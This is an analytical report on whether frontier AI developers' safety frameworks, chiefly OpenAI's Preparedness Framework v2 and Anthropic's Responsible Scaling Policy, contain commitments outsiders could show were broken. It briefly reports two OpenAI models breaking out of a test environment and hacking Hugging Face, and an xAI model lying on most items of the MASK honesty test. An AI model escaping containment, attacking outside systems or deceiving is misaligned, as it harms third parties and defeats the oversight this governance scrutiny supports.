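# Do judgment-based AI risk determinations make safety commitments unfalsifiable?

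## What is a judgment-based risk determination?

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will assess and limit severe risks from those models. Most frameworks contain thresholds, which are described levels of capability or risk, such as the ability to help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The developer promises to take protective steps once a model reaches a threshold. Usually the developer also decides whether a model has reached it, and this report calls that decision a determination. Developers also make determinations when they decide whether their safeguards, the measures that keep a dangerous capability from doing harm, are good enough.

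A commitment is judgment-based when its trigger or content depends on the developer's own determination rather than on a fact that others can check directly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, commits the company to publishing its reasons for any material change to the document within 30 days. A reader who knows the date of the change can check whether OpenAI met that deadline. By contrast, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company not to deploy a highly capable model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. Critics argue that nobody could ever show that such a promise had been broken. Developers reply that the science of testing models is too immature for fixed rules. Both arguments depend on which steps require judgment, and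 the easiest way to see this is to follow one determination from start to finish.

### Where the frameworks came from

The research organisation METR proposed the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September, and OpenAI followed in December with a beta version of its own. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include both companies, describes the shared logic as "if-then", meaning that if a model can do X, the developer will do Y before going further. This is practical because a developer need not build expensive protections against abilities that no model has yet, but commits in advance to building them when the abilities arrive.

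In most frameworks, the "if" has two stages. The developer first asks whether the model has a capability that could enable extreme harm without extra safeguards. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and asks whether the model is now safe enough to release or train further.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had done so by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

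Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* (February 2026) that most AI risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn parts of it into law. One of these is California, where Senate Bill 53 requires a "large frontier developer" to write, publish and comply with a framework. A developer falls into this category if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earned, with its affiliates, over $500 million in the previous calendar year (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025).

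### Which version of OpenAI's framework applies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a good example because it specifies who decides and in what order. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, still appears to be in force. No version 3 had appeared by early December 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report of 17 November on its newest models, keeps version 2's risk categories and levels. But OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment. Six weeks later, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

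The Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described at the time as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The two documents overlap, and both contain almost the same sentence about "holistic judgment". But OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under the California law.

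### One determination, step by step

Version 2 covers three "Tracked Categories" of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High could significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while a model at Critical could open a route with no precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Models at High need sufficient safeguards before deployment, and models at Critical also need them during development.

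Suppose OpenAI wants to release a new model and is checking it against the High threshold for biology. A model meets this threshold if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. Assistance is "counterfactual" if it goes beyond what the same people could have done with the tools available in 2021.

OpenAI starts with automated tests, which it calls Scalable Evaluations. In biology, these cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release, and include questions such as how to troubleshoot a laboratory process. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, and their best supporting software, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

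OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" score for each automated test in advance. This is the closest the procedure has to a fixed rule, but a score above the threshold doesn't by itself trigger a High determination. It indicates only that the model *may* have reached High.

The scores go into a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that affect how to read them. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders. The company's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and appoints the chair, who makes the final decision within the group. The group's determination draws on the test results but also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI's example of such evidence is how methodologically robust the tests were. This latitude is understandable, because a high score would mean little if the test questions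 had leaked into the training data.

The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which may involve expert testers, outside evaluators or laboratory studies. OpenAI describes the finding of "not crossed" only for the case where the scores stayed below their indicative thresholds, so it is unclear what the group can do if the scores exceed those thresholds but the group does not believe them. On a strict reading, it must either accept that the model is High or order a deep dive. On a looser reading, it can still find "not crossed" on holistic judgment alone. The document rules out neither reading, but it says the next steps "can include" these options, which favours the looser one.

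If the group finds that the model is High, OpenAI staff compile a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the harm could occur, match each to a safeguard, give evidence of how well the safeguard works, and estimate the remaining risk. They also choose how to measure each safeguard's efficacy and what level it must meet. An appendix gives examples of safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its use and checking customers' identities, but OpenAI warns against reading them as a definitive checklist.

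The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. It can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose alternatives. The group's role is advisory, and OpenAI's leadership, defined as the chief executive or their designee, makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", and leadership can decide without its participation.

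The board of directors can reverse leadership's decisions or impose different ones, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. However, Version 2 does not require the board's approval before a release. For major deployments, OpenAI also promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for deploying, with redactions where it thinks them necessary.

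OpenAI applied these thresholds to Astra, then an unreleased model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that test results and expert assessments together had led it to conclude that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it designated the model as Critical outright. OpenAI had written in version 2 of the framework that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability.

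### Where judgment enters

Judgment enters this procedure at five points, two of which lie outside the sequence of tests and reports.

| Question | What version 2 provides | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Does the framework cover this model? | It must have a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses | The Safety Advisory Group, where the case is ambiguous |
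| Has the model crossed a threshold? | Test results plus "holistic judgment" | The group, subject to leadership |
| Are the safeguards enough? | They must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | The group advises, leadership decides |
| Does a rival's conduct permit weaker safeguards? | OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released or developed a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI, with no separate procedure |
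| What does the text mean? | No general rule of interpretation | OpenAI, whose advisory group oversees adherence |

The decision about which deployments the framework covers may matter most, though it gets the least attention. OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release externally, but other cases require judgment. Agents for internal use are covered if they represent a "substantial" increase in capability, and updates to existing models are covered if the increase is "unexpectedly significant". If OpenAI decides that one of these falls outside the framework, the later steps do not follow, and there may be no Capabilities Report to question.

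The clause about rivals combines OpenAI's own judgment with things outsiders can see. OpenAI may lower its requirements only if it assesses that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. If OpenAI quietly relaxed a requirement on these grounds, an outsider who found out could show that it had broken the public acknowledgement condition without having to assess the risk.

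Test results cannot settle every question about what the text means, as the puzzle about high scores shows. OpenAI promises to investigate reports of noncompliance, and its employees can raise concerns internally, but it has not named an outside body to decide what a disputed clause requires.

### Vague words, open discretion and the right to amend

Complaints about frameworks often conflate vague wording, discretion and the power to amend. To see how these differ, suppose a developer promises not to release any model that scores above 80% on a particular virology exam. The rule is precise, and anyone with the exam and the model can apply it.

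If the score is replaced with "any model that gives meaningful help to a weapon-maker", the rule becomes vague. It stays vague even if an independent panel applies it, because two honest panels could disagree about what "meaningful" covers. Version 2 has many such terms, including "meaningful", "robust and effective" and "reasonably hardened targets". In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced Version 2, OpenAI claimed stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, objects that the sections on safeguards generally lack any level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI could meet this objection to vagueness by stating how confident it must be that a safeguard works, without giving up any of its authority to decide. *Evaluating AI Providers’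 Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve companies' documents, also blames vague commitments for making it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word.

If the exam rule added "unless the chief executive decides that the score is misleading", the number would be as exact as before, but the developer would have discretion. Clearer drafting would not remove that discretion, because the clause already states who may set the score aside. OpenAI is open about this in version 2, which sets out the powers of the advisory group, leadership and the board. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, found that the leading developers' newer frameworks sometimes lack clear decision authority. When a framework doesn't name the decision-maker, outsiders cannot tell whose judgment to examine.

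Finally, a developer may have the power to amend the promise itself. Even if the exam rule is exact and has no exceptions, the developer could change the 80% to 90% next month. If it does so before a release, it has still kept the promise in force on the day of the release. OpenAI describes version 2 as a "living document". The advisory group reviews proposed changes and leadership decides, as with any other decision, and OpenAI has set no limits on what a change may contain. To weaken a safeguard because of a rival, OpenAI must meet all the conditions in the clause on rivals, but it could rewrite that clause through the ordinary process without meeting any of them.

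Readers can at least trace amendments when the developer publishes each version. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, four of them from between February and May 2026. Anyone testing a determination against an amended framework must first establish which version applied when the developer made the determination.

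## What would make a safety commitment unfalsifiable?

Suppose a developer promises, "When we determine that a model has reached this threshold, we will apply these safeguards." To prove a breach based on the wording alone, a critic must show that the developer made the determination and then failed to apply the safeguards. But the developer controls whether it makes the determination. If it never does, it can leave out the safeguards and still keep its promise as written, however dangerous the model is.

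A developer that promises safeguards "when a model reaches this threshold" breaks its promise if the model reaches the threshold without them, whatever the developer thinks. If the promise instead says "when we determine that a model reaches this threshold", a developer that overlooks or denies the danger has not broken it. Critics care most about this case because that is the developer outsiders most need to catch.

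The words "we determine" can also make a breach easier to show. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026), the safety report on a coding model, states that the company was treating the model as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that it had reached that threshold. Anyone who wanted to hold OpenAI to its safeguards for High models could cite that decision instead of having to prove what the model could do.

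### The case against judgment-based promises

The complaint is about as old as the frameworks. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, Campos (2023) argued that developers must define how much risk they will accept in order to "make commitments falsifiable". His model was the American nuclear regulator, which requires reactor designs to meet a theoretical limit of one damaged core in 10,000 years. A company with a limit like that would have to change a number in public before it could accept more risk. But engineers can only estimate such a frequency, not observe it directly, so some of the judgment would move from the threshold to the estimate.

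In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman objects that OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk "doesn't really say anything", because that standard would be right for any dangerous capability. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes a broader criticism of Anthropic's policy, which in version 3 dropped the company's commitment to pause if it could not meet its own safety requirements. Mowshowitz describes the new approach as "we will make reasonable-to-us arguments" and concludes that "there are no commitments, only statements of intent".

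If these critics are right, outsiders also learn very little from the promises. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that adopting such a policy should be "a strong and reliable signal" that a developer would notice danger and react to it. METR also wanted outsiders to be able to verify whether the developer was carrying out its commitments. But if no conduct could break a promise, a reckless company can make it as easily as a careful one and get the same trust. Oliver Habryka, whom Mowshowitz quotes, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast.

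Developers also have a motive to decide that a model is below the threshold. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls that when he and METR developed the idea of such policies, one goal was to create "forcing functions" that would make companies work urgently on safeguards. But a developer can postpone that work by deciding that its model hasn't reached the threshold. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes Karnofsky as saying that Anthropic's old policy instead created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". That pressure affected the one step that the developer controls, though Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls under it.

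Some similar-sounding criticisms concern faults other than unfalsifiability. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) analysed what OpenAI's framework allows, encourages, requests or demands. They found that it requests tests for a few risks and demands none, partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". But any written promise can be ignored, and ignoring it would break it, which could not be shown if the promise were unfalsifiable. Their point about overrides is stronger. Because the framework lets OpenAI's leadership reject its advisers' recommendations, a rejection is not a breach.

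A company may also avoid promising anything. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, observed that Google DeepMind's first framework often used the word "aim" but never "commit". A developer that says only that it aims to run a test has made no commitment that anyone could falsify.

### What could turn out to be false

A safety commitment is unfalsifiable when no obtainable evidence could show that the statement "the developer complied with its framework" is false. The definition refers to this statement because the commitment itself is a promise, which can be broken but is neither true nor false.

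Compliance is also separate from safety. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) grades a company's adherence to its framework separately from the framework's effectiveness, meaning how far it would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it. A company could follow a poor framework and still have an accident, or breach its framework and still release a model that does no harm, so the outcome alone does not prove whether the company complied.

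The philosopher Karl Popper, who made falsifiability famous as a mark of science, pointed out that people can always rescue a failing theory by reinterpreting it or adding an assumption that explains away the bad result. He accepted new assumptions that made a theory easier to test. A developer can explain away a worrying score in a similar way. If it claims that the test questions leaked into the training data, someone can write fresh questions and run the test again. There is much less to check if it claims only that its experts feel the score is too high. The comparison is limited because rival scientists can usually repeat an experiment, while outsiders often cannot test a model before its release.

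### Four ways to show a breach

A developer that controls the determination can still break its promise, most obviously by making the determination and then not applying the safeguards. Developers often publish their determinations, so outsiders may be able to see that one was made. Among the safeguards, anyone can test whether a released model refuses dangerous requests, but outsiders can't easily see how well the developer protects the model from theft or monitors its use inside the company.

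This approach works only if the developer announces its determination or someone leaks it, because otherwise outsiders cannot show that the developer ignored it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, reported that OpenAI did not answer questions about whether the models met its Critical standard.

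A developer can also break its promise by announcing a determination it does not believe, for example that a model is not over the threshold when its leaders think it is. The evidence would be in emails, draft reports, minutes and the memories of staff, so outsiders would normally need a whistleblower or a court order to get it. Sometimes a company might expose itself, for instance by advertising to customers an ability that it denies in its safety report.

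It also matters whose belief counts. At OpenAI, leadership makes the final decision, so a memo in which the Safety Advisory Group expressed concern would not prove that the chief executive was insincere. Looking for evidence of lying would also miss honest people who talk themselves into the convenient answer, which is the more likely failure if Karnofsky is right about the pressure.

A developer may sincerely reach a determination that no reasonable assessor could have reached on the same evidence. To show this, a reviewer needs the test results, the methods, the expertise to interpret them and ideally access to the model. Developers publish only some of this material. Anthropic supplied non-public material for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026. METR found that the risk report did not adequately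 support its conclusion. That is a serious criticism, but it does not show that no reasonable assessor could agree with Anthropic, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

Unsettled science also makes it harder to show that a determination is unreasonable, because more conclusions count as reasonable. If model testing is too immature for fixed rules, as some developers argue, outsiders will also struggle to fault those developers' determinations.

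Finally, the developer may skip a step that it promised to take. If OpenAI released a covered model without compiling a Capabilities Report, for example, it would have broken its procedure whether or not the model was dangerous. A reviewer could check this from dated records without knowing any biology. The developer holds the records of its internal steps, but anyone can notice when a promised publication is missing. But a developer can take every promised step and still misjudge the risk.

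Evidence that a determination was dishonest or unreasonable helps show a broken commitment only if "when we determine" requires an honest and reasonable determination. Legal doctrines differ on when such a duty exists, but the ordinary meaning of the words suggests one. Deciding whether a model is dangerous is different from deciding whether one feels like adding safeguards, because a developer can answer the first question dishonestly or absurdly. A developer could avoid even this duty by promising safeguards "if we choose, for any reason or none", a promise it could never break because it would always be free not to choose.

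### One test score and four clauses

Suppose a company tests a new model's ability to troubleshoot virology lab work. The warning level is 60%, and the model scores 72%. The company decides that the test overstates the model's ability because some of the questions had leaked into the training data. It publishes the score and releases the model with no extra safeguards. Much depends on which of the following clauses the company's framework contained.

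| Clause | Has the company broken it? | What else could show a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| "We will not release a model that scores above 60% without extra safeguards" | Yes | Nothing more is necessary |
| "If we determine that a model gives meaningful help to weapon-makers, we will add safeguards before release" | Not on these facts alone | Proof that the company disbelieved its own explanation, or that no reasonable assessor could accept it |
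| "We will publish our reasons within 30 days" | Not before the deadline | No published reasons on day 31 |
| "We will take appropriate measures" | Nobody can show it | An agreed standard of what is appropriate |

With the fixed score, the company has broken its promise even if it is right about the leaked questions. The drawback of a rule that leaves no room for judgment is that a harmless release can count as a breach. The rule also depends on the company running the test and reporting the result honestly, unless outsiders can run the test themselves.

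xAI came close to these facts in 2025. According to Gallagher, its framework of August 2025 barred the deployment of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. One week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI's defence was that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher answers that the risk of losing control is arguably greater when models act as agents. The exact number had not prevented an argument, but it had narrowed it. Nobody needed to ask what xAI believed about the model's honesty. The only question was whether the rule covered coding models.

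The invented company's commitment applies only "if we determine" that its model is dangerous. The company has not determined this, so nobody can show that it ignored such a finding. The natural reply is Mowshowitz's argument in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) that if a model does very well on all the tests for some property, "either you should presume property [X] or you needed better tests". By this reasoning, the company must accept the score or admit that it had based its warning level on a bad test, but admitting this would not break its promise.

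More evidence could show that the determination was unreasonable or insincere, but the company would hold that evidence. If the company had rerun the test with fresh questions before the release and the model had scored 70%, the leak would no longer explain the result, and a determination based only on the leak would look unreasonable. An internal message calling the leak a convenient excuse would be evidence of insincerity.

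The publication clause covers much less, but anyone can check whether the company met the deadline. If the company has published no reasons by day 31, it has broken its promise, even if the model is harmless. A single sentence about leaked questions would probably be enough to comply, because the clause sets no standard for the reasons. That sentence would still be useful, since it would commit the company to a specific explanation that others may be able to test.

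"Appropriate measures" is the weakest of the four. The company can reply that no extra measures were appropriate, given the leak. The clause is vague, but it doesn't expressly let the company decide what is appropriate, so an outside body with its own standard could find a breach. The current frameworks would give that body little help. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining the risk they will tolerate in terms that outsiders can verify. Most people would agree that a company had broken the promise if it admitted to a grave danger and did nothing, but not if a score of 72% exceeded a warning level of 60% and the company had a plausible explanation.

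### Unbreakable, unobservable or undecided

Critics who call a commitment unfalsifiable may mean that no conduct could break it, that outsiders could not discover a breach, or that everyone can see the facts but nobody has the authority to settle the dispute.

The critique shows that the developer controls whether it makes a determination, but not that judgment-based commitments are unbreakable. The developer does not have the same control over whether the determination was honest or reasonable, or whether its staff took the steps they had promised, because it can't change those facts later by deciding otherwise. A promise becomes unbreakable if its trigger is "if we choose", or if the developer's reading of its own framework is always final. If that reading were always final, even the 60% limit would be unbreakable, because the developer could declare that the limit did not apply.

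A developer's power to amend its framework comes closer to making the framework impossible to break, though outsiders can at least see the changes that the developer publishes. Habryka thinks version 3 of Anthropic's policy meaningfully broke a promise, although he accepts that the policy always allowed for revision. A permitted revision does not breach the policy, but it can still be a good reason to trust the company less.

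This makes Mowshowitz's "no commitments" too sweeping. In a second post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*, he identifies periodic risk reports and a safety roadmap as some of the "soft" commitments that matter most. Anthropic would break these procedural commitments if it stopped producing the documents while the promise was still in force. His claim that "the central principle is trust" is better supported, because Anthropic decides which arguments are strong enough and can change the policy's contents at any time.

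The critique is much stronger as a claim about what outsiders can observe. If a developer promises safeguards whenever a model is dangerous, outsiders can test the released model and may be able to show that it was dangerous. If the promise depends on the developer's determination, they must also find out what the developer knew and believed at the time, and most of that evidence is in the developer's files. But access to the evidence can change while the wording stays the same, since an employee may come forward or a court may order the company to hand over its records. An investigator might easily test a clause that a newspaper reader could never show to be broken.

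Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that access to information would not be enough. In the view of accountability that Rost adopts, people must be able to see what the developer did, and a competent body must be able to demand a justification and impose consequences. Developers write the standards for their voluntary commitments, run the tests and decide how to act on the results. Rost therefore rates these commitments "failing" on accountability, the lowest of four grades, but acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's judgments.

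Gallagher found the same gap when OpenAI and its critics disagreed over which safeguards GPT-5.3-Codex required: "No independent body exists to resolve disputes like this before a model ships." California's law now allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

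The critics are largely right about this gap, but judgment-based wording did not create it. xAI's limit was a number, and there was still no independent body to rule on whether it covered a coding model, so replacing every "we determine" with a test score would not solve the problem. A breach can still be shown without such a body, because readers can compare 71.9% with the 50% limit, consider xAI's excuse and reach their own conclusion.

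## How much room for judgment do the published frameworks leave?

xAI's 50% limit is an exception, because most frameworks contain few numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) compares the documents of twelve companies. The researchers gave each framework a score out of 100%. Anthropic did best with 34%, Cohere did worst with 8%, and the median was 18%.

The scores on individual criteria show more clearly than the totals how much room for judgment each company kept. The totals don't measure discretion directly, because a company loses marks for having no chief risk officer as well as for writing "may" instead of "will".

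### How the researchers scored the frameworks

The researchers took their 65 weighted criteria from a 2025 paper by Campos and his colleagues, which adapted practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Campos is the critic who wanted companies to define how much risk they would accept. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions. Risk identification covers how a company looks for dangers and works out how they could cause harm. Risk analysis covers how much risk the company accepts and what measurements it uses as limits. Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and governance covers who makes, challenges and audits the decisions.

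On each criterion, a framework scores 0% if it doesn't mention the practice, 50% if it gives decent information but leaves important gaps, and 100% if it is exemplary, with intermediate scores of 10%, 25%, 75% and 90%. A firm promise scores higher than a discretionary one. One researcher gave the initial scores for governance and another gave the rest, then two more checked all the scores for consistency.

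| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 11% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 24% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 22% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
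| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best existing practice among the twelve on each criterion. They give the total as 54% in their abstract but 51% in their results section. The difference matches an inconsistency in risk analysis, where they give the best achievable score as 28% in one place and 39% in another. The 28% can't be right, because it is OpenAI's own score and other companies beat OpenAI on some of the criteria, so 54% is the better total.

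That is three times the median, which suggests that many companies could write firmer frameworks without inventing anything. But on 24 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five leading developers. The researchers acknowledge that such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

### Clear decision-makers, vague standards

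The companies did fairly well at explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. Nine of the twelve scored at least 50% on this, and Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each scored 75%. They did much worse at explaining what would make a decision wrong. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable standards for its safeguards against misuse, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to trick the model into dangerous answers succeed.

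Capability thresholds were similar. Eight companies scored 10% or less for quantifying them, and the wording was typically "meaningful uplift", without a definition of "meaningful". OpenAI gave a rare number in its AI self-improvement category, where a model meets one threshold if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. An outsider would still need OpenAI's internal records to apply this threshold.

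No company scored above 50% for its commitment to pause. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at its Critical threshold but didn't say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models but used weaker language about models it had already released. Meta would stop development if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. xAI said that it "may" shut a system down if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", so it could decide that the risks met that standard and still do nothing.

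Companies also put off saying what their safeguards will be. Google DeepMind listed measures that its response "may include", and OpenAI described "potential safeguards" without committing to them. The researchers accept that waiting may be practical when nobody knows which safeguards will work. But if a company chooses its safeguards only after it has built the model, nobody can compare them with an earlier promise.

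Several companies had linked their standards to their rivals' conduct. Anthropic and OpenAI could lower their safeguards if a rival lacked equivalent protection. Google DeepMind could justify a release by arguing that it added little to the risk from competitors' models. Under Meta's "uniquely enable" test, a rival's release could take an unchanged Meta model below the threshold. The researchers worry that when one company lowers its standards, it also lowers the baseline for the others. The Frontier Model Forum argues, by contrast, that companies with fixed thresholds could lose out to less careful competitors. Clauses tied to rivals' conduct also make a breach harder to show, because a critic has to assess two companies' safeguards instead of one.

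Two companies loosened their wording while the study was under way. In August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout its framework and replaced its promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" with a statement that it "may notify" them. It also dropped specific capability thresholds from its draft. Grok 4, which xAI released that July, had exceeded the draft's cybersecurity thresholds.

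Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with an "appropriate governance function". The researchers note that a company may change its published text without changing what it does. But neither company explained its changes, so outsiders can't tell whether either had learned something or was making its promises easier to keep.

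### What the scores miss

The researchers scored companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a careful company that writes little will score badly, and one that breaks its promises can score well. xAI, for example, got credit for its commitments on publishing risk information although it had released Grok 4 without a safety report. The scores also reflect whether a framework contains a practice, regardless of its quality, so a company could earn high marks for a precise threshold set far too high to catch a dangerous model.

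Low marks are also an imperfect measure of discretion. The criteria describe an ideal that the researchers took from much older industries, and some of the marks concern practices that have little to do with discretion. For example, no company scored above 10% for committing to look for previously unknown kinds of risk. A company could make that commitment without removing a single "we determine" from its framework.

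Other raters have reached different rankings. The study puts Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Stein-Perlman, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The researchers attribute the difference to their focus on written commitments, since other ratings also credit safety research and published test results. They also disclose that SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, had helped write the framework of third-ranked G42.

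The study is a second edition. SaferAI published the first in October 2024. In that edition, it judged all of a company's public documents, including safety reports on individual models. There appears to be no third edition. The researchers later added a note about version 3 of Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic's score is still for version 2.2, from May 2025.

The Future of Life Institute's index of summer 2026 is more recent but has a wider scope. Its grades combine safety frameworks with technical risk assessment, documented harms and other matters, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. The institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published "fuller" frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely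 independent audits.

### The wording of seven frameworks

The newest text in this comparison is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's text is still version 2. The wording for the other five companies comes from the versions the study scored in 2025. It may be out of date for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, because the Future of Life Institute reported updates.

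| Company and version | Who decides | What binds the decision | What the company discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 (July 2026) | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" | They must explain whether the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits" | A Risk Report every three to six months, noting each redaction |
| OpenAI, 2 (April 2025) | "Leadership is responsible for all final decisions" | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | For major deployments, test results and "our reasoning for the deployment decision" |
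| Google DeepMind, 3.0 (September 2025) | An "appropriate governance function" | It assesses risk "holistically" | It aims to tell governments of a "material risk to overall public safety" |
| Meta (February 2025) | A leadership team | Whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | The risks it covers and documentation for its models |
| xAI (August 2025) | Not clearly stated | Whether risks are "material and unjustifiable", plus the 50% limit on lying | Test results, and it "may notify" law enforcement |
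| Microsoft (as scored in 2025) | Senior executives whom it designates | New tests with safeguards in place, but no numerical limit | Capabilities, limitations and "the model's risk classification" |
| Amazon (as scored in 2025) | Senior leadership receives any result above a threshold | An aim to "not expose critical capabilities" that could create severe risks | The risks it covers and documentation for its models |

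The standards all leave the company to decide most of what they mean in practice. A critic who thinks that a risk was not "justified" or that safeguards did not "sufficiently minimize" it has to argue about values and evidence, because the text sets no threshold for either.

The companies differ more in what they disclose. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 contains no promise to publish test results, so outsiders might never learn what the company determined or why. OpenAI promises to give its reasons, but only for major deployments, and the study found no commitment to alert anyone when a model reaches the Critical threshold. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that Astra had reached that threshold, though its framework may not have required it to disclose this at that point.

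Anthropic's framework has changed the most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the policy had also contained procedural commitments from the start, such as appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer. In version 3, Anthropic dropped the general commitment to pause, for reasons related to its competitors, and added more procedures.

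In version 3.4, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor is close behind, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make the same argument about their own, it will delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to know whether either situation applies. To show that it broke one of these promises, a critic would therefore have to show that it had clear evidence about its competitors, which it expects to lack in many cases.

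### Which promises can outsiders check?

By a rough count, Anthropic's version 3.4 contains ten promises that any reader can check from public documents:

- Four concern Risk Reports. Anthropic must publish one every three to six months, describe the position on a date no more than 30 days before publication, cover every publicly released model, and include a list of required contents.
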